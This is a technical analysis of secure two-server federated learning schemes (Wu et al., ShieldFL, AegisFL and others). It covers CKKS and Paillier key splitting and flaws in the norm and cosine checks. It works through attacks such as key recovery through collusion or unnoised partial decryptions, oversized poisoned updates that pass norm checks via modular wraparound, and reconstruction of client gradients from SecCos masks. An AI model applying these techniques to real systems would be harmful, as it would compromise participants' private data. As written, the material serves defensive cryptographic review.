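The arithmetic is easiest to follow with $n = 1$, where every polynomial is a single number. Let $q = 10{,}000$, $sk = 3$, $a = 4321$ and $e = 2$. The public key is then (7039, 4321). A client encodes 1.50 with $\Delta = 100$ as 150. With $u = 1$ and no further noise, the ciphertext is (7189, 4321). Decryption gives 7189 + 3 × 4321 = 20,152, which is 152 modulo $q$, or 1.52 after division by 100. The error of 0.02 comes from $e$, the noise in the public key, and is far smaller with realistic parameters. Chen, Qu and Xu (2024) used $\Delta = 2^{40}$ in *AegisFL*, another two-server scheme, and found that models trained under encryption were as accurate as models trained without it.

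Multiplication is the reason for using CKKS at all. The product of two decryptions is

$$(c_0 + c_1\, sk)(c_0' + c_1'\, sk) = c_0c_0' + (c_0c_1' + c_0'c_1)\, sk + c_1c_1'\, sk^2.$$

A server can compute all three coefficients without knowing $sk$, but the third one multiplies $sk^2$, so the result isn't an ordinary ciphertext. The key centre therefore publishes an evaluation key that hides $P \cdot sk^2$, where $P$ is an extra number called the special modulus. The server uses this key to convert the three coefficients into an ordinary ciphertext with two.

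The product also contains the scaling factor $\Delta$ twice. Chen and colleagues divide by $\Delta$ after each multiplication, as is standard. Wu and colleagues' printed steps don't include this division, without which every cosine would be $\Delta$ times too large. They probably just left it out of the write-up.

### Packing thousands of coordinates together

CKKS can handle whole vectors at once because a polynomial with, say, 2,048 coefficients can hold many coordinates. A client in Wu et al.'s scheme cuts its update into blocks of length $n$, pads the last one with zeros and encrypts each block. Chen and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits has 101,770 parameters, so an update would take 50 ciphertexts at $n = 2{,}048$, compared with 101,770 using Paillier with one number per ciphertext.

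Wu and colleagues describe the packing incorrectly. They fit $n$ real numbers into one ciphertext by using each pair as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. This works for addition, but multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies the complex numbers, not the separate coordinates. For example, the update (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1. Packed as $0.6 + 0.8i$, its square is $-0.28 + 0.96i$, whose parts add up to 0.68 instead of 1. If the servers followed the description exactly, the norm check would reject this honest update. The usual solution is to pack one real number per slot. Standard CKKS has $n/2$ slots per ciphertext, so an update that fills 50 ciphertexts under their packing would need 100.

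Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the coordinates directly as coefficients. A client encrypts each block twice, once in the normal order and once with the coefficients after the first reversed and negated. For $n = 2$, the update (0.6, 0.8) becomes $0.6 + 0.8X$ and $0.6 - 0.8X$. Since $X^2 = -1$, their product is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, the squared norm. In general, the product's constant term is the inner product of the two vectors, and the other terms are irrelevant. This uses all $n$ coefficients, so sending the update twice takes about as much bandwidth as sending it once with half as many slots. The server also does less work, because in standard CKKS it would still have to add up the slots by repeatedly rotating the encrypted vector.

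### Two shares of one key

Two-trapdoor encryption is the method that splits the secret key between the two servers. In CKKS the key centre picks a random $sk_1$ and sets $sk_2$ so that

$$sk = sk_1 + sk_2 \bmod q.$$

Each holder then computes a partial decryption, $d_i = c_1 \cdot sk_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is fresh noise. Adding both partial decryptions to $c_0$ gives $c_0 + c_1 \cdot sk$, as in ordinary decryption, plus a little noise.

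In the example, let the shares of the key 3 be 6789 and 3214, which add up to 10,003, or 3 modulo 10,000. Without noise, the partial decryptions of (7189, 4321) are 5269 and 7694. The sum 7189 + 5269 + 7694 is 20,152, which is 152 modulo 10,000, as before. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because every value of the other share is equally likely.

Paillier needs a slightly different method because its key is an exponent. The key centre finds a multiple $S$ of $\lambda$ that leaves remainder 1 when divided by $N$, so that $c^S = 1 + mN$ modulo $N^2$. For $N = 15$ and $\lambda = 4$, $S = 16$ works, and the centre can split it by giving 7 to one server and 9 to the other. Raising the ciphertext 158 to these powers modulo 225 gives 77 and 53. Their product modulo 225 is 31 = 1 + 2 × 15, so the hidden number is 2. *A Restrained Paillier Cryptosystem and Its Applications for Access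 Control* (2019) uses the Chinese remainder theorem for a split of this kind. *Cloud-based Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Consumption for Sharing Economy* (2020) describes a threshold version that allows more than two shares. Each user holds a share, and any group above a set size can decrypt by combining partial decryptions.

Two arrangements are simpler than splitting the key, but both have problems. All the clients could share one secret key and keep it from the server, but Zhao (2022) points out in *Skefl* that the server could then pass one client's ciphertext to another client, who could decrypt it. Qin and colleagues make a similar complaint about PEFL and say that ShieldFL's split key deals with it. Alternatively, each client could have its own key. A colluding client could then decrypt only its own updates, but the server would have to compute on ciphertexts under different keys.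 Wu and colleagues say that this slows the scheme, increases traffic and can reduce the model's accuracy.

### Server 1 and one client can rebuild the key

In Wu et al.'s scheme, the pairs of shares that link server 1 with each client are further splits of the same $sk$. With $n$ clients, the key centre makes $n + 1$ splits:

| Holder | Shares |
|---|---|
| Server 1, which receives the updates | $sk_1$, and $sk_{s_i}$ for every client $i$ |
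| Server 2 | $sk_2$ |
| Client $i$ | $sk_{u_i}$ |

Server 1 and client $i$ can decrypt the aggregate together at the end of a round because

$$sk_{s_i} + sk_{u_i} = sk \bmod q.$$

But the same equation means that if any client gives its share to server 1, server 1 can add the two shares to get the full key and decrypt without server 2. In the example, client 1's pair could be 2468 and 7535, which again add up to 10,003. Server 1 already holds 2468, so once the client sends it 7535, it can recover the key, 3.

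This collusion breaks the privacy of every client, because all of them encrypt under the same public key. Server 1 receives all the updates, and the keys stay the same throughout training, so it can also decrypt any updates it has stored from earlier rounds. If enrolment is open, as it might be with a phone app, the operator of server 1 can enrol its own client instead of recruiting one. This would be harder in a group of hospitals that know each other.

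Server 2 can't do the same, because its share $sk_2$ and a client's share $sk_{u_i}$ come from different splits of the key, and adding them gives a random number. Even all the clients together would lack the matching shares, which are all on server 1.

Wu and colleagues say that their analysis allows for malicious clients and at most one corrupted server, and that honest clients' data stay private as long as the two servers don't collude. Cryptographers normally assume that a single attacker controls all the corrupted parties. In that case, an attacker who controls server 1 and one client stays within the stated limits and can read everything. The privacy claim holds only if we also assume that server 1 never colludes with a client. The proof doesn't rule out this attack, because it covers what the servers see but omits the clients' key shares.

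ShieldFL seems to have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues promise to resist encrypted poisoning "without compromising privacy", but Wu and colleagues say that both schemes use the same key distribution. If so, Qin and colleagues give ShieldFL too much credit. Its split key stops a client from decrypting another client's update alone, but a client working with server 1 still can, which was Zhao's original worry.

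Zhong and Wang assume that clients will try to collude with server 1, so they use one key pair for the updates and another for the new model. The two servers each hold a share of the secret key for the updates, and the clients hold only the secret key for the model. A client that leaks its key to server 1 therefore reveals only the model, which it could have passed on anyway. The disadvantage is that server 1 sees the new model, because it unmasks the aggregate before encrypting it for the clients.

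AegisFL also uses two key pairs but hides the model from both servers. The servers convert the encrypted aggregate from one key to the other, and server 2 sees it only under a random mask. However, server 2 holds the entire secret key for the updates, so privacy depends on the uploads never reaching it. Wu et al.'s scheme could keep its split key and add a similar conversion step. This should add little overhead, since the servers would convert only one aggregate per round, however many clients there are.

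### Why partial decryptions need noise

The key can leak even without collusion. A partial decryption is the product of $c_1$ and a key share, and whoever receives it usually knows $c_1$, so without added noise they could divide by $c_1$ to recover the share.

Suppose server 1 sends client 1 the exact partial decryption 4321 × 2468, which is 4228 modulo 10,000. The inverse of 4321 modulo 10,000 is 81, so the client computes 4228 × 81 to get 2468, server 1's share. It then adds its own share, 7535, to get the key, 3. Server 2 could do the same, because server 1 sends it partial decryptions during every check. Server 1 prevents this by adding noise. If the noise is 2, the client receives 4230, and the same calculation gives 165 instead of 3.

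*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) shows that even ordinary CKKS decryption has this problem. The decrypted result $c_0 + c_1 \cdot sk$ still contains the noise that protected the ciphertext. Someone who has the ciphertext and the full result can subtract $c_0$, divide by $c_1$ and obtain $sk$. Li and Micciancio tried this attack on the main open-source libraries after computing variances, logistic functions and exponentials. The attack recovered the key in most settings, often within seconds, and they give a slower method for settings where simple division fails.

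Their attacker is passive and only needs to see decrypted results, which every client in federated learning receives. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes almost the same case, in which several data owners encrypt their data under a common key and receive the finished model. One of them may then recover the key from the model and decrypt the others' data.

The standard remedy is noise flooding, adding enough noise to the result to hide the noise already in it. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, explain that the amount needed depends on the computation, because each operation increases the hidden noise. Planning for the worst case can require impractically large parameters, so they recommend specifying the computation in advance, estimating its noise and never using the same settings for a different computation. OpenFHE,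 HElib and HEAAN add flooding noise, Lattigo rounds the result instead, and Microsoft's SEAL comes with a warning not to share decrypted results. Alexandru and colleagues note that the attack and the remedy also apply to partial decryptions.

Wu and colleagues add noise to partial decryptions, but they draw it from the same narrow distribution as the encryption noise. This stops simple division, but it isn't flooding. Server 1 also sends every client a partial decryption of the same aggregate, each with its own noise, which may be a weakness. After adding its own part, client $i$ knows $c_1 \cdot sk + e_i$, and clients who pool their results can average away the $e_i$. With a standard deviation of 3.2, a common choice for encryption noise, about a thousand colluding clients could almost certainly recover $c_1 \cdot sk$ exactly by rounding the average, then divide by $c_1$ to get $sk$. More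 advanced methods might need fewer clients. This is a much smaller risk than collusion with server 1, but a scheme meant for thousands of phones should rule it out.

AegisFL has a more immediate problem because, in its published algorithms, server 2 decrypts norms, inner products and mean values for server 1 without adding noise. Server 1 made the ciphertexts, so it can turn each result into one exact linear equation in the coefficients of the secret key, as in Li and Micciancio's attack. With the 30 clients in Chen and colleagues' experiments, server 1 gets up to 92 results per round, three for each client and two for the previous model. After about 90 rounds, it would have enough equations to solve for the key's 8,192 coefficients without colluding with anyone. This calculation follows from the algorithms as written and isn't a published attack. The attack would fail if server 2 rounded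 its results or added flooding noise.

### Is the example large enough?

CKKS becomes harder to break as the ring dimension grows and easier to break as the modulus grows. In comparing their scheme with Paillier, Wu and colleagues give the example of a ring dimension of $n = 2{,}048$ and a 56-bit modulus $q$ for 128-bit security, which means that an attacker would need about $2^{128}$ steps to break the encryption.

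The Homomorphic Encryption Standard, which a group of researchers and companies published in 2018, lists the largest modulus for each dimension at this security level. For dimension 2,048, the limit is 54 bits if the secret key's coefficients are −1, 0 and 1, and 56 bits if they come from the same distribution as the noise. The example is therefore at or slightly above the limit, even before counting the special modulus $P$.

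The security estimate has to include $P$, because the evaluation key is public and its modulus is $P \cdot q$. In the multiplication method that Wu and colleagues use, $P$ needs to be about as large as $q$, or the added noise would overwhelm the product. This makes $P \cdot q$ about 112 bits long, twice the limit. The security level is roughly proportional to the dimension divided by the length of the modulus, so the example would provide around 60 bits of security instead of 128.

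Doubling the dimension to 4,096 nearly fixes this, because it raises the limit on the modulus to 109 or 111 bits. Each doubling of the flooding noise would remove a bit of precision or require another bit of modulus. Chen and colleagues use a dimension of 8,192 and a 200-bit modulus, which is below that dimension's limit of 218 or 220 bits.

Even with larger parameters, CKKS would take less space than Paillier. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so at full packing the example takes 2 × 56 bits, or 14 bytes, per coordinate. Chen and colleagues' settings take 50 bytes per coordinate, or 100 with both copies of each block, while a Paillier ciphertext takes 768 bytes. The example considerably understates the space a secure version of CKKS would need.

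### The key centre

Wu and colleagues assume that the key centre is fully trusted. If someone breaks into the centre, or the centre keeps a copy of $sk$ and later misuses it, splitting the key gives no protection. In their design, the centre can't delete $sk$ after setup if new clients may join later, because each new client needs a fresh split of the same key.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with different levels of trust may not agree on such a centre. They suggest distributing its role through threshold cryptography or distributed key generation, possibly with a blockchain to make the process auditable, but leave the details and the extra communication to later work.

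The two servers can generate the public key jointly fairly easily. They agree on a random $a$, and each picks a secret share $sk_i$ and publishes $-a \cdot sk_i + e_i$. Adding the two published values gives a public key for $sk_1 + sk_2$, which nobody has ever held in full. The evaluation key is harder to generate because $(sk_1 + sk_2)^2$ contains the product $sk_1 \cdot sk_2$, which neither server can compute alone. Creating the clients' shares is also difficult, since nobody would have the full key to split. Giving the clients a separate key would solve both this problem and the collusion problem.

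The servers can compute such products jointly with secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. In *An Efficient Framework for Collusion Resistant Multiparty FHE*, Jadoul, van Leeuwen and Zajonc (2025) describe a class of such schemes, in which the parties first compute shared data together and then use homomorphic encryption for the main task. They criticise many existing designs for not considering collusion between servers and other parties, which is also the main gap in how Wu et al.'s scheme distributes keys.

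## Checking the norm of an encrypted gradient

ShieldFL and Wu et al.'s scheme require each client to divide its update by its length before encrypting it. A malicious client can skip this step, and nobody can tell from the ciphertext. The servers have to check, because an overlong update would otherwise count for far more than it should.

The servers could normalise the encrypted updates themselves, but this requires a square root and a division, which are much harder to compute on encrypted numbers than addition or multiplication. In *Efficient, Private and Robust Federated Learning*, Hao, Li and colleagues have the clients normalise their own updates, which they can do easily before encryption, and the servers check the result. They report that this roughly halves the computation and communication.

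The check needs only the squared norm, $x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$, which should be 1. The squares take most of the computation because each one is a product of two encrypted numbers, and a model with a million parameters needs a million squares for every client.

### SecJudge: squaring with the second server's help

ShieldFL's norm check is called SecJudge. Paillier can't square an encrypted number, so server 1 needs help from server 2, without letting it see the number. Wu and colleagues describe how ShieldFL handles this in its cosine check: server 1 adds a random mask to every encrypted coordinate, and server 2 decrypts only the masked values. SecJudge presumably applies the same method to a single vector:

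1. For each encrypted coordinate $x$, server 1 picks a random mask $r$, adds it and partly decrypts the result.
2. Server 2 finishes the decryption and sees $x + r$. It squares these values, adds up the squares, encrypts the total and sends it back.
3. Since $(x+r)^2 = x^2 + 2rx + r^2$, server 1 has to remove $2rx$ and $r^2$ for each coordinate. It knows $r$, so it can do this under encryption by multiplying the encrypted $x$ by the known number $2r$.
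4. The two servers decrypt what is left, which is the squared norm.

An honest client with the update (0.6, 0.8) multiplies it by 10, because Paillier needs whole numbers, and encrypts (6, 8), whose squared norm is $10^2 = 100$. With masks of 5 and 3, server 2 sees (11, 11) and returns an encrypted 121 + 121 = 242. Server 1 subtracts 2 × 5 × 6 + 2 × 3 × 8 = 108 for the mixed terms and 25 + 9 = 34 for the squared masks, leaving 100. It does this on ciphertexts, so it sees only the final result. The masked values that server 2 sees could come from any update if the masks are random over the whole range from 0 to $N-1$.

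### ESecJudge: squaring inside the ciphertext

CKKS can multiply ciphertexts, so server 1 can do the squaring alone. In Wu et al.'s version, ESecJudge, server 2 only helps to decrypt and add:

1. Server 1 multiplies each encrypted block of the update by itself, which squares every coordinate in the block.
2. It adds a random mask to every square, partly decrypts the results and sends them to server 2.
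3. Server 2 finishes the decryption, adds up all the masked squares and returns the total.
4. Server 1 subtracts the sum of its masks and accepts the update if the result is 1.

For the gradient (0.6, 0.8), the squares are 0.36 and 0.64. With masks of 5.21 and −2.47, server 2 receives 5.57 and −1.83 and returns their sum, 3.74. Server 1 subtracts the sum of the masks, 2.74, and gets 1.00. Server 1 learns only this number about the update, and the number is uninformative for an honest client because it is always 1.

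Server 1 must use new masks for each client. If it reused them, server 2 could subtract one client's masked squares from another's and see how their squared coordinates differ. Wu and colleagues choose separate masks for each client at the start of their figure, but they omit the client's index from the masks later in the figure and in the security proof. This is probably a slip in the notation, but a programmer who took it literally would reuse the masks and leak these differences.

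ESecJudge also sends more data than it needs to. Server 1 sends server 2 each block separately, although it could add the masked blocks together first and send a single ciphertext. Wu and colleagues do this in their cosine check.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

If server 1 accepted only a sum of squares of exactly 1, it would reject nearly every honest client. CKKS leaves a small error in each decrypted number, and the errors accumulate in the sum. With independent errors of about $10^{-6}$ per square, the total for a million coordinates would be off by about 0.001. Paillier has a similar problem because of rounding. For example, three equal coordinates of 0.577 become (6, 6, 6) when multiplied by 10 and rounded, and their squares add up to 108 instead of 100. A larger scaling factor reduces the error but rarely removes it.

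The servers therefore need a tolerance, such as accepting any squared norm between 0.99 and 1.01. Too tight a tolerance would hurt honest clients for more than one round, because Wu and colleagues' scheme also lowers the credit score of any client that fails the norm check.

This tolerance helps an attacker very little. The upper limit of 1.01 allows an update to be 0.5% too long, which raises its influence by about 1% at most. Even a tolerance ten times larger would be a minor weakness compared with having no check.

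The lower limit matters too, because short updates can distort ShieldFL's weights. Suppose seven of ten clients send (1, 0) and three attackers send (−1, 0). As before, the attackers get no weight. If they could send (−0.5, 0) instead, their inner product with the poisonous baseline, which is one of their own updates, would fall from 1 to 0.25, and together they would get 18% of the weight. The norm check prevents this because their squared norm, 0.25, is below the lower limit.

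A more serious problem is that Paillier works modulo $N$, so a squared norm of $N + 1$ looks the same as 1. With the toy key $N = 15$, a client can encrypt (4, 0), whose squared norm is 16. This reduces to 1, so the update passes even though it is four times the allowed length.

An attacker can do the same with a real key. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, and there are efficient ways to find them even for huge numbers. The attacker adds $N$ to the expected squared norm, writes the total as a sum of four squares and uses their square roots as coordinates. The resulting update is enormously long, but the norm check doesn't stop it. The direction check may still expose it by producing a "cosine" far outside the range from −1 to 1. This attack follows from the arithmetic and isn't a published experiment. To prevent it, the servers would also have to check that each coordinate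 is small enough, which adds work. CKKS also uses a public modulus, so it needs the same protection.

### Two coordinates in one complex number

The packing that Wu and colleagues describe breaks ESecJudge altogether. A pair of coordinates becomes $a + bi$, and

$$(a + bi)^2 = (a^2 - b^2) + 2ab\,i.$$

Adding the two parts gives $a^2 - b^2 + 2ab$ instead of $a^2 + b^2$. The earlier update (0.6, 0.8) failed for this reason.

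Larger updates fare worse. If the coordinates behave like independent random numbers centred on zero, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. An honest update with a million coordinates then scores about 0, give or take 0.002, so the servers would reject almost everyone. But an attacker can pass easily. For example, the update (5, 12) scores 25 − 144 + 120 = 1, even though its length is 13. Wu and colleagues' experiments could hardly have worked this way, so their code probably packs the numbers differently.

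One repair is to multiply each complex number by its conjugate, which has the opposite sign on the imaginary part:

$$(a + bi)(a - bi) = a^2 + b^2.$$

Multiplying $a + bi$ by its conjugate gives $a^2 + b^2$, which is 1 for (0.6, 0.8) and 169 for (5, 12). CKKS allows a server to conjugate encrypted numbers without decrypting them, as long as the key centre publishes an extra key for this. The same method can compare two updates, since the real part of $(a + bi)(c - di)$ is $ac + bd$. The servers then have to ignore the imaginary part, which is no longer zero.

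The more common fix, one real coordinate per slot, still lets a malicious client put a nonzero value in the imaginary part. Suppose it fills a slot with $\frac{5}{3} + \frac{4}{3}i$. The real part of the square is 25/9 − 16/9 = 1, so if the servers ignore imaginary parts, the update passes with a coordinate of 1.67. A larger imaginary part can offset a larger coordinate in the same way, so this packing alone doesn't limit the norm. Multiplying the slot by its conjugate instead gives 41/9, which reveals the oversized value. The servers should therefore use the conjugate with either packing.

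AegisFL's second, reversed copy of each block serves the same purpose as the conjugate, but the client supplies it. A malicious client could send two copies that don't match, for example (3.6, −4.8) and (0.1, −0.133), whose inner product is about 1. The servers need to check that the copies agree or compute the second one themselves.

### Recovering the norm from a masked update

Qin and colleagues avoid multiplying hidden numbers together. Their clients don't encrypt the update $g$ but add a random mask $r$ to it. Server 1 receives $g + r$, and server 2 knows $r$ because it generates the same mask from a seed that the client sent it. The squared norm then follows from an identity:

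$$\|g\|^2 = \|g + r\|^2 + \|r\|^2 - 2\,(g + r)\cdot r.$$

Server 1 can compute the first term and server 2 the second. Only the inner product needs something from both of them, and Paillier is enough for this because one of the two vectors is readable to the server that does the multiplying:

1. Before training, server 2 encrypts every coordinate of $r$ under its own Paillier key and sends the ciphertexts to server 1.
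2. When $g + r$ arrives, server 1 multiplies each encrypted coordinate of $r$ by the matching coordinate of $g + r$ and adds up the results. This gives the encrypted inner product.
3. Server 1 also computes $\|g+r\|^2$ and sends both values to server 2.
4. Server 2 decrypts the inner product, computes $\|r\|^2$ and combines the three terms.

Let $g = (3, 4)$ and $r = (2, -1)$. Server 1 sees only the masked vector $g + r = (5, 3)$ and some ciphertexts. It computes the masked vector's squared norm, $25 + 9 = 34$, and its encrypted inner product with $r$, $5 \times 2 + 3 \times (-1) = 7$. Server 2 decrypts the 7, computes $\|r\|^2 = 5$ and gets $34 + 5 - 2 \times 7 = 25$, the squared norm of $g$.

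Qin and colleagues state that server 2 learns only the norm and the cosine, but it can also find $g \cdot r$ by subtracting $\|r\|^2$ from the inner product, which gives 7 − 5 = 2 in the example. Since $g \cdot (2, -1) = 2$ and $g$ has length 5, $g$ must be either (3, 4) or (−1.4, −4.8). With a million coordinates, one extra equation reveals very little. Server 1 could still easily prevent this leak by combining its two terms under encryption and sending only the result, 34 − 14 = 20. Server 2 would then add 5 to get the squared norm, 25, and learn nothing else.

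This method measures the norm instead of testing whether it is 1, so clients don't have to normalise. The servers divide by the measured norm when they compute the cosine and the aggregation weight. If a client makes its update six times longer, the division cancels the scaling, and the client stays in the round. Server 1 can also read the masked coordinates and reject any that are too large, which helps to prevent the remainder trick.

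The disadvantage is that server 2 learns the norm of every client's gradient each round, which gives some indication of how well the model already fits that client's data. In ShieldFL and Wu et al.'s scheme, all honest clients submit gradients with the same norm, so the servers don't get this information.

Qin and colleagues run the check on a compressed copy of the update to save time, so the norm they obtain is approximate.

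### Letting clients supply the norm

Trusting the norm that the client reports takes the least computation. According to Qin and colleagues, *SAMFL* (Guan, Bao and colleagues, 2024) does this. But a client can misreport its norm without the lie being obvious. Suppose the reference direction is (1, 0) and the attacker sends (3.6, −4.8), which has length 6 and a true cosine of 0.6. If the attacker reports a norm of 3.6, the server computes a perfect cosine of 1. If the server also uses the reported norm to rescale the update, the result is 1.67 times too long.

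A reported norm is useful if the servers verify it. In *ScionFL* (2022), the client submits its norm, and the servers square it and compare it with a squared norm they compute under secure multiparty computation. The client also submits the reciprocal, and the servers check that the two numbers multiply to 1. For the gradient (3, 4), the client would submit 5 and 0.2. This saves the servers a square root and a division, but they still have to compute the squares. In the version of their scheme that uses FLTrust's rule, Kasyap and colleagues also have clients send the encrypted reciprocal of the norm. A false reciprocal would have the same effect as a false norm, so any scheme of this kind needs to check it.

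Clients can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show the server that their updates meet a limit without revealing the updates. Nie and colleagues have each client prove that its model meets their limits on distance and cosine. The proof also covers the mask, so a client can't prove something about a good model and then submit a bad one. Their proof system only handles addition and multiplication, so they square both conditions to remove the roots and the division. As printed, squaring the cosine also removes its sign. If the reference is (1, 0), the short backward model (−0.1, 0) has a cosine of −1, which becomes 1 when squared, so the model passes a test meant to reject it. The client should also have to prove that the inner product is positive. In *ByzSFL*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to schemes that prove only a limit on the norm, because these don't stop attacks that depend on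 direction. In their scheme, clients compute their own FLTrust scores and prove that they did so correctly.

### What a fixed length does to training

Forcing every update to length 1 changes how the model learns, even when all clients are honest. Ordinary gradients shrink as the model approaches its best state, so the steps get smaller. For example, if a model has one parameter $w$ and error $w^2/2$, its gradient is $w$ and its best value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training moves $w$ from 0.25 to 0.225, then to 0.2025, and on towards 0. With a normalised gradient, every step has length 0.1, so $w$ moves from 0.25 to 0.15, then to 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05.

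Lowering the learning rate over time fixes this fairly easily, and Wu and colleagues' update rule allows it. With many clients, the aggregate may also shrink by itself, because their gradients point in different directions near the best model and partly cancel.

Changing the learning rate can't restore the differences in gradient size between clients that normalising removes. Suppose three hospitals train the same model, which has one parameter, $w$. The best value of $w$ is 0 for two of them and 3 for the third, and each hospital's gradient is $w$ minus its best value. With ordinary gradients and equal weights, training settles at 1, the average of the best values, because there the third hospital's gradient is large enough to balance the other two. With normalised gradients, all three have the same size, so the two hospitals that agree outweigh the third and training settles around 0, the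 median.

This helps security if the third client is malicious, since it can't gain influence by sending a larger update. If it is an honest hospital with unusual patients, the model serves it worse, and this happens before the direction check has reduced anyone's weight. FLTrust's rescaling, which Qin and colleagues adopt, doesn't help the third hospital either, because all the clients' updates still have the same length.

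## Comparing directions in ShieldFL and how it exposes gradients

ShieldFL compares directions twice in every round, first with the previous aggregate and then with the poisonous baseline. Both comparisons use a protocol called SecCos, which computes only an inner product because the updates have length 1. (The previous aggregate is usually shorter than 1, because it averages vectors that point in different directions. This shrinks the first set of cosines by the same factor, so the lowest is still the lowest.)

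Ma and colleagues designed SecCos to measure the distance between two encrypted gradients. SecCos also gives server 2 the exact difference between them in each coordinate. If server 2 then learns the previous aggregate, which every client knows, it can recover every update.

### SecCos step by step

Let $x$ be a client's encrypted update and $y$ the encrypted reference. As Wu and colleagues describe the protocol, server 1 hides both vectors with one random mask $r$, which has a separate random number for each coordinate:

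1. Server 1 adds $r$ to both vectors under encryption, partly decrypts the results and sends them to server 2.
2. Server 2 finishes the decryption and reads $x + r$ and $y + r$. It computes their inner product, encrypts it and sends it back.
3. Server 1 removes the mask's effect, still under encryption, and sends the resulting ciphertext to server 2.
4. Server 2 partly decrypts this ciphertext and returns it. Server 1 finishes the decryption and reads the cosine.

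Wu and colleagues don't spell out the removal in step 3, but it follows from multiplying out the brackets. For each coordinate $k$,

$$(x_k + r_k)(y_k + r_k) = x_k y_k + r_k(x_k + y_k) + r_k^2,$$

so the inner product that server 1 wants is

$$x \cdot y = (x+r)\cdot(y+r) - \sum_k r_k(x_k + y_k) - \sum_k r_k^2.$$

Server 1 knows the mask, so it can remove both sums under encryption, as in SecJudge. For the first sum, it multiplies the ciphertexts of $x_k$ and $y_k$ and raises the product to the power $N - r_k$, which gives an encryption of $-r_k(x_k + y_k)$. This takes one exponentiation per coordinate.

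Suppose the update is (0.6, 0.8), the previous aggregate is (0.8, 0.6) and the mask is (5, −3). (ShieldFL would first scale the decimals up to whole numbers.) Server 2 sees (5.6, −2.2) and (5.8, −2.4), whose inner product is 32.48 + 5.28 = 37.76. Server 1 then subtracts three things:

- the mask times the update: 5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.6
- the mask times the aggregate: 5 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 2.2
- the mask times itself: 25 + 9 = 34

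This leaves 0.96, which is the correct cosine.

### Subtracting one masked vector from the other

The flaw that Wu and colleagues found is in step 2. Both vectors carry the same mask, so server 2 can cancel it by subtracting one from the other:

$$(x + r) - (y + r) = x - y.$$

In the example, (5.6, −2.2) minus (5.8, −2.4) is (−0.2, 0.2), exactly the difference between the update and the previous aggregate. A larger mask wouldn't help, because the subtraction cancels a mask of any size. Picking a new mask for each client doesn't help either, because server 1 applies the same mask to the client's update and to the copy of the aggregate sent with it.

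If server 2 knows that the previous aggregate was (0.8, 0.6), it adds the difference and gets the client's update, (0.6, 0.8). It can do this for every client in the round. The servers aren't supposed to know the aggregate, but any client can give it to them.

Server 2 can also recover the first client's update if another client reveals its own. Say a second client sends (1, 0), and server 1 masks it with (−2, 4). Server 2 sees the masked update (−1, 4) and the masked aggregate (−1.2, 4.6), and subtracting the aggregate from the update gives (0.2, −0.6). Subtracting this from the first client's difference gives (−0.4, 0.8), which is the first client's update minus the second's. If the second client tells server 2 that it sent (1, 0), server 2 can add that and again get the first client's update, (0.6, 0.8).

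Server 2's operator could also enrol a client of its own. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't break the semi-honest assumption, since the server still follows the protocol. That is debatable, because a rule against collusion between servers and clients would forbid it, though a scheme with open enrolment can't enforce such a rule. ShieldFL also seems to let server 1 rebuild the key with one client's help, so one dishonest client is probably enough for either server.

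In their introduction, Wu and colleagues say that a malicious client can reconstruct the other clients' updates by itself. This overstates the attack. Clients never see the masked vectors, so server 2 has to take part.

Wu and colleagues list experiments with the attack among their contributions. The subtraction hardly needs testing, as it is exact.

### What server 2 learns without help

Even without help from a client, server 2 learns more than it should. It gets the difference between every two clients' updates, and from these differences it can compute the cosines that only server 1 is meant to see, because the cosine of two vectors of length 1 is 1 minus half their squared distance. For example, the difference (−0.2, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.08, so the cosine is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

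When SecCos compares the poisonous baseline with itself, the two masked vectors are identical, so server 2 can also identify the update ShieldFL selected as the suspect.

The difference between an update and the aggregate can be nearly the same as the update itself. If 100 clients send unit-length updates that are almost at right angles to one another, their average has a length of about 0.1. Subtracting this average changes each update by about a tenth of its length, so server 2 can read all the updates approximately without knowing the aggregate.

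Server 2 can also use the fact that every update has length 1. In the example, let the unknown aggregate be $(a, b)$. The two clients' updates are then $(a - 0.2,\ b + 0.2)$ and $(a + 0.2,\ b - 0.6)$, and both have length 1:

$$(a-0.2)^2 + (b+0.2)^2 = 1, \qquad (a+0.2)^2 + (b-0.6)^2 = 1.$$

Only two aggregates satisfy both equations, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.2). The first is correct, and the equation from a third client would normally rule out the second.

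Wu and colleagues generalise this, stating that server 2 can solve for an update with at most $2n + 1$ coordinates, where $n$ is the number of clients. That count is too high because it includes one equation twice and another $n$ times, once for each client. The one they count $n$ times also assumes that the aggregate has length 1, which is true only if all the clients that contribute to it agree. The remaining $n$ equations are enough for about $n$ coordinates. Since a model usually has far more parameters than clients, this method would rarely work within a single round. For larger models, Wu and colleagues suggest that server 2 could guess the updates with probabilistic attacks.

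### Combining the rounds

Server 2 can do much better if it keeps its data from earlier rounds. The attack in this subsection follows from the protocol as Wu and colleagues describe it and isn't a published result.

In each round, server 2 knows every update except for one unknown vector, the previous aggregate. It also knows the weights, because it can compute the cosines with the baseline. The new aggregate is the weighted average of the updates, and the weights add up to 1, so

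$$g_\Sigma^{(t)} = g_\Sigma^{(t-1)} + \sum_i w_i \left(g_i^{(t)} - g_\Sigma^{(t-1)}\right).$$

Server 2 can compute the sum on the right from the differences it already has, so it knows exactly how the aggregate changes from one round to the next. If it learns the aggregate of any one round, it can compute the aggregates of all earlier and later rounds, and from them every update in training. A client that takes part in a single round can therefore expose the updates of every client, including those that left before it joined.

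Server 2 may not need a client to find the missing vector. If the operator publishes the finished model, and server 2 knows the starting model and the learning rates, server 2 can add up the known changes and solve for the vector.

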